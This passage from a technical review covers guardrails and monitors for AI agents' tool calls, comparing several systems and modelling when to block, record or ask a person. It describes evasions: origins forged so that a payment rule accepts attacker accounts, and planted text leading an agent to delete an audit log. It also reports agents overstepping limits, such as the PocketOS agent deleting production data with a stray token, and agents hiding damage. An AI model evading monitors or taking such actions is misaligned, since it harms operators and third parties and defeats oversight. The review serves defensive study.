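Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks and compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in which a language model reviews commands. They ran Auto Mode on Claude Sonnet 5, first with its default rules and then with Tether's policy in its instructions.

| Benchmark and monitor | Attacks stopped | Harmless runs stopped |
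|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest, Tether | 100% of 199 | 2.3% of 218 |
| MonitoringBenchHonest, Auto Mode | 86.9% | 35.3% |
| MonitoringBenchHonest, Auto Mode with policy | 82.4% | 14.7% |
| LinuxArena, Tether | 100% of 145 | 5.0% of 1,372 |
| LinuxArena, Auto Mode | 97.9% | 5.7% |
| LinuxArena, Auto Mode with policy | 98.6% | 1.7% |

These runs include only actions that Tether can trace, so they leave out background processes and database queries, which Tether can block but not trace. Sistla and colleagues also report that 28.2% of runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena would need a model to read the content, for example because the agent put malicious code in a file it was allowed to edit.

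Tether's figures for harmless runs are probably too favourable, because its developers refined the policy on benchmark runs until it no longer blocked too many harmless ones. A company with a new policy should expect more false denials at first.

Sistla and colleagues give no figure for Tether's overhead, though they say tracing noticeably slowed their experiments. Tracing must account for most of the overhead, because checking a remembered fact is quick. A check that needs no language model takes less than a millisecond in Tiffany and colleagues' Sapien, whose rules also depend on earlier calls.

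### Three ways to apply one policy

Tether's labels follow each file, whereas *ToolGuardian* (July 2026) checks for risky combinations of calls. In one case, an agent reads customer records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub. The task permits both calls, but another rule blocks the workflow because a sensitive read comes before an update to an outside service.

*ToolGuardian* compares three ways of applying its policy: logical rules that a solver evaluates, ordinary Python code, and a language model (gpt-oss-120b) with the policy in its prompt. All three received the same facts about the tools and the task. Each correctly classified all 20 test scenarios, 12 with a single call and eight that combined several calls.

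| Version | Correct | False denials | Harmful scenarios allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three, full policy | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Model with a shortened prompt | 15 of 20 | 4 | 1 |
| Code without rules for combinations | 16 of 20 | 0 | 4 |

The shortened prompt left out the explicit rules and a table of risky combinations, so the model had to infer which sequences were dangerous. The weakened code still judged every individual call correctly, and all four of its mistakes were in scenarios that combined calls.

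The perfect scores are weak evidence that the methods would work on new workflows. *ToolGuardian* warns that its small set of scenarios was designed together with the rules, so the scores mainly confirm that each method applied the policy as intended.

The methods also differ in token use. With the full prompt, the model used an average of 2,748 input tokens and 586 output tokens per evaluation, so fifty evaluations would take about 167,000 tokens. The solver and the code use none. The shortened prompt roughly halved the model's token use, but the model made five mistakes with it.

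### What a memory costs

The state takes little space to store, but it is harder to share. If Firm 7 runs two agents with separate counters, each can read 200 invoices an hour, for a total of 400. Amazon's histories don't extend across accounts or regions, and if a request passes through another company's gateway, that gateway has to forward a token that links the request to the session. Sistla and colleagues leave the case of agents that start other agents to future work.

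The state can also be ambiguous. Suppose a user asks an agent to forward an invoice from Acme and answer a question from Bob, and the agent searches the inbox twice. Sapien can't always match each search to a task, so it keeps both possibilities until a later call rules one out. Anyone reviewing a denial has to reconstruct the same possibilities.

Changing a rule can interrupt work in progress. When somebody adds or updates a Dogwood rule about past events, Amazon ends the open sessions, because their histories no longer match the rules.

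A check that takes earlier events into account can block harmless work. Of Tether's 74 false denials, 17 came from commands that incidentally opened secret files, such as a text search across the whole disk. *ToolGuardian*'s rule for the database and GitHub checks only the order of the calls, so it would also block a GitHub update that contained nothing from the database, unless someone had written an exception.

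Tether's context label causes a similar problem. The company in the example wants its agent to use `servers.csv` for local checks. But once the agent reads the file, its context is labelled Sensitive, and no later action lowers that label. Under the sample policy, the agent then can't upload even an unrelated report to GitHub. Sistla and colleagues say they could add an action that lowers a label, but somebody would have to decide when to use it.

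The context label is strict because a model can paraphrase. If the agent summarises a private file in its own words, software that looks for copied text will find no match. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, which traces data through an agent's context, tool calls and stored memory. On 400 scenarios introduced in the same paper, NeuroTaint reached an F1 score of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES, a label-based system. NeuroTaint analyses a run only after it has ended, so it can't block a call. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes CaMeL, a preventive approach that separates an agent's plan from outside data and restricts how that data can influence the agent's actions.

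An attacker can also forge an origin. Kekatos and colleagues added one line to the text available to the agent, presenting the attacker's account as an ordinary entry in the records. Their rule then accepted 94% of the payments it had previously flagged. They changed the rule to accept an account number only if it came in reply to a lookup the agent had made. The forged line no longer worked, and the rule caught as many attacks as before with no extra false alarms. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still get around the rule.

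### Measuring how much memory is enough

Existing benchmarks don't record enough to show how much history a guardrail should keep. AgentDojo's runs have no timestamps, so nobody can use them to compare a limit of an hour with a limit of a day. They also have no approvals, because the user sends only one message, at the start. Kekatos and colleagues found explicit permission before a change in 52.5% of runs in τ-bench, a benchmark where customers talk to the agent throughout, but τ-bench has no attacks.

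One proposal is to record twelve fields for each event, including the time, the session, the source of the data, any approval, and the state before and after. To follow it, Firm 7 would need to add the source of each value, the approval, and the invoice's earlier state to its log entry for call B.

With such records, researchers could give live agents the same long tasks under four versions of a guardrail that differ only in memory. One would have no memory, and the others' memory would cover the past hour, the whole session, or every session that uses the same key. Tiffany and colleagues compared Sapien with lists of allowed tools, but the lists had no memory and also ignored the calls' arguments, so the test doesn't show how much memory contributed.

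Tests should include attacks spread over several sessions and attacks with forged origins. If a guardrail that tracks one session at a time stops nearly as many attacks as one that tracks all sessions together, companies can avoid the work of sharing state between sessions. If many attacks succeed only because the count restarts with each session, the guardrail has to keep a count for each API key across sessions.

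## When to block a call and when to record it

When a guardrail flags a call, the software can either block it or let it run, record it and raise an alert. The better choice depends on how much harm each is likely to cause.

Let p be the chance that a flagged call is harmful, L the loss if a harmful call runs, r the share of that loss that people can undo after an alert, and C the cost of blocking a harmless call. Recording costs p(1 − r)L on average, because only harmful calls cause a loss and people undo part of it. Blocking costs (1 − p)C, because it does damage only when the call was harmless. Blocking is therefore better when:

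p(1 − r)L > (1 − p)C

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.01, L is $10,000 and C is $5. If nobody can undo any of the loss, recording costs an average of $100 per flagged call and blocking costs $4.95, so Firm 7 should block. If people can undo 99% of the loss, recording costs $1, so Firm 7 should record. With these values, recording becomes the better choice when r reaches about 95%.

Blocking can be worthwhile even when almost every alert is false. If one flagged call in 1,100 is harmful and nobody can undo the loss, recording costs about $9 per flagged call, while blocking costs $5.

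The value of r depends on whether staff read alerts in time as well as on backups. If Firm 7 could reverse every loss but its staff read only half the alerts in time, r would be 0.5. Recording would then cost $50 per flagged call in the first example, and blocking would be better.

L should include other people's losses. Most of the harm from call D, the reminder about invoice 90, falls on another firm. If Firm 7 counted only its own losses, it would let too many such calls through.

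### Error rates and delays

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents software that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. In the paper's example, a user asks for a summary of customer feedback, and planted text makes the agent request a database query that also deletes the audit log. Aegis extracts all the text from a call's arguments and compares it with 22 patterns, such as those typical of malicious database queries. It also checks the call against the operator's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for up to five minutes while a person decides.

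In a test, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six false alarms were database queries containing the word OR, so an agent that often writes such queries would probably have a higher false alarm rate. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds on a local deployment.

Yuan and colleagues chose the 48 attacks from documented techniques, which Aegis's 22 patterns are also designed to detect. Aegis caught all 48, but it could still miss up to about 6% of similar attacks. It could miss a much larger share of new kinds of attack, and none of its patterns would catch a reminder with the wrong invoice number.

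*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a program that can allow a call, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review. A warning lets the call run, so it is a form of recording. The program uses 170 rules and can also consult a language model about any call the rules don't block.

AgentTrust gave the right answer in 95.0% of 300 scenarios using rules alone, with a median delay of 1.72 milliseconds. Adding the model lowered accuracy to 88.0% and raised the delay to about 1.5 seconds.

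Anthropic has also published error rates for Claude Code's Auto Mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a quick first stage that flags anything suspicious and a slower second stage that reconsiders only what the first flagged.

| System | Harmless calls flagged | Harmful calls missed |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 6 of 500 | 0 of 48 |
| AgentTrust, rules only | 3 of 133 | 7 of 129 |
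| AgentTrust, rules and model | 12 of 133 | 1 of 129 |
| Auto Mode, first stage | 8.5% of 10,000 | 6.6% of 52 |
| Auto Mode, both stages | 0.4% of 10,000 | 17% of 52 |

With the model added, AgentTrust caught six more harmful calls but also flagged nine more harmless ones. Its accuracy fell because accuracy counts a needless warning and a missed attack equally. If L is $10,000, C is $5 and nobody can undo the loss, the model is worth adding when more than about one call in 1,400 is harmful, ignoring its fees and delay.

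Yang wrote the rules and labelled all 300 scenarios alone, so the test mainly shows that the rules match their author's judgment. A second set has 630 scenarios, but Yang added rules for some of the scenarios AgentTrust had got wrong and kept those scenarios in the test. The paper gives the accuracy on this set as 96.7% in one place and 95.4% in another.

Anthropic's test data came from real work. Its employees' agents made the 10,000 calls, and in the 52 harmful cases an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few harmful cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

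Anthropic's account also suggests that C is small for a coding agent. After a false denial, the agent usually has to retry only once, because it receives the reason and finds another way. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks a person. C would be higher for an agent with only one way to do its job, such as Firm 7's, which has a single tool for sending reminders.

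### Whether PocketOS could get its data back

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes the April 2026 deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran into a problem with a credential, decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume, and then found a token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says Railway's process gave no warning that the token could also delete production data.

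Crane writes that every Railway token had full access. Abdelwahab says Railway did offer tokens limited to one workspace or project, but accepts that the process didn't make the right choice obvious.

According to Crane, Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they were deleted with it. The newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the rest. By then it was Saturday, and people were arriving to collect rental cars from firms that had lost their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

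Railway later recovered all the data. Abdelwahab explains that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable.

Crane couldn't have known r on that Saturday, and the rental firms lost a working day despite the later recovery. An operator this unsure whether recovery is possible should assume a low r and block the deletion.

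The endpoint that could delete PocketOS's whole production database belonged to Railway, as a reader points out in the comments on *AI didn't delete your database, you did*. The essay blames PocketOS for having that endpoint, but PocketOS is more to blame for the stray token and the lack of a recent backup elsewhere.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Where the reports showed whether recovery was possible, 40% of cases involved a permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to reverse. These figures cover files rather than APIs, and people may be more likely to report serious losses. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases, so operators shouldn't rely on the agent to report problems.

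### Asking a person to approve

The software can hold a flagged call until a person approves or rejects it, instead of blocking it outright. This works only if the person reads the request. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that only three of 16 AI agent users said they read approval prompts carefully, and that 13 used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto Mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

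The study supports a product that Anthropic sells. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

People outside the software industry did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, where they supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Those who approved each action separately blocked 60% of the actions that went beyond the task and spent an average of 142 seconds on decisions. Some of the actions they let through were fairly harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight.

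Another group could set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about.

Prompts work better when they include more information. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions. In one scenario, an agent is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals, but the file it wants to send contains the raw invoices. A conventional prompt only briefly describes the action. The best version also states the user's original limits and explains how the file came to contain forbidden data.

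| Prompt | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Full log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Explanation of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The difference in harmful approvals between the last two rows could be due to chance. Half the requests were harmful, far more than people would meet in ordinary work, where they might be less alert.

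We can put these results into the sum. Suppose p is 0.01, L is $10,000, nobody can undo the loss, and a reviewer's time costs $60 an hour. If C is $5, blocking costs $4.95 per flagged call. Asking a person costs about $25 with the best prompt, nearly all of it from harmful calls that the reviewer approves. If C is $50, blocking costs $49.50 and asking costs about $32. Approval is therefore most useful when a false denial is expensive.

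Operators can also ask users for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products in which the user approves a whole plan instead of each step. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. This suggests people read plans more carefully, although they may have rejected some for reasons unrelated to safety. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends that prompts state whether the user can undo an action, and that irreversible actions require extra confirmation.

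### Delayed deletion and dry runs

Delayed deletion, such as the 48-hour delay that Railway (2026) added to its API, increases r. The agent can continue its work, and the owner can reverse a mistake without a backup.

The owner has to notice the deletion before the 48-hour delay ends. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the delay ends on Sunday afternoon, before most offices reopen. A week-long delay would cover the weekend but use more storage. The agent also mustn't be able to skip the delay. *How to test AI agents that call your APIs without losing data* (Innocent, 2026) recommends a separate path for permanent deletion that only a person can authorise.

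The same idea can apply to other actions, such as the gym cancellation. If the invoicing service held each reminder for ten minutes, Firm 7 could cancel a mistaken one before the customer saw it. But delaying changes can't help if call E is part of copying a customer list, because nobody can take back data that has already left.

In a dry run, the software shows what a call would change without changing it. Railway's dashboard similarly collects proposed changes for the user to review before they take effect. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that keeps an agent's changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and undid it, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes.

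Innocent suggests testing agents against a mock server, which imitates an API's replies without touching real data. Such a test would show that an agent tends to call a delete operation, but not which records it would delete in production. Innocent's article is on the website of Apidog, which sells mock servers.

These options take work to build. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build products with AI agents. One developer wanted users to be able to undo anything the agent did, but 22 of the 35 said controls increase engineering costs.

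### Trying a rule in record-only mode

An operator can run a new rule on live calls for a few weeks and record what it would have blocked. For example, Firm 7 could test its limit of 200 invoice reads an hour this way during the year-end reconciliation, and a false alarm wouldn't interrupt the work.

The trial has to be long enough to reveal rare mistakes. If a rule flags none of 3,000 harmless calls, its false-alarm rate is probably below 0.1%. After 300 harmless calls with no flags, the rate could still be as high as 1%.

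Record-only mode lets harmful calls through during the trial, so it suits actions that Firm 7 can reverse. A ban on deleting invoices should block calls from the first day unless the service keeps deleted invoices for a while. Firm 7 can first test the ban on old logs, where a mistake does no harm.

A record-only trial also can't show how the agent reacts to a denial. It might correct the call, give up or look for another route, as the agent at PocketOS did when its credential failed. To measure C, Firm 7 could next turn on blocking for a small share of sessions and compare them with the rest.

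### Data for the decision

Firm 7 needs separate figures for each kind of call, because a wrongly deleted invoice and a wrongly worded reminder have different values of L and r.

| Figure | How Firm 7 could measure it |
|---|---|
| p | Have staff judge a random sample of flagged calls |
| L | Add up the costs of past incidents, including costs to customers and other firms |
| r | Delete test records, restore them, and time how long staff take to read the alert |
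| C | Count the retries, delays and abandoned tasks after false denials |
| Reviewers' error rate | Plant harmless imitations of dangerous requests among real ones |

Rough figures are often enough. Suppose staff examine 400 flagged calls and find four harmful ones. The best estimate of p is 1%, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.5%. If L is $10,000 and C is $5, then for any p in that range, Firm 7 should block when nobody can undo the loss and record when people can undo 99% of it. The uncertainty about p affects the choice only if r is between about 88% and 98%, in which case staff would need to examine more calls.
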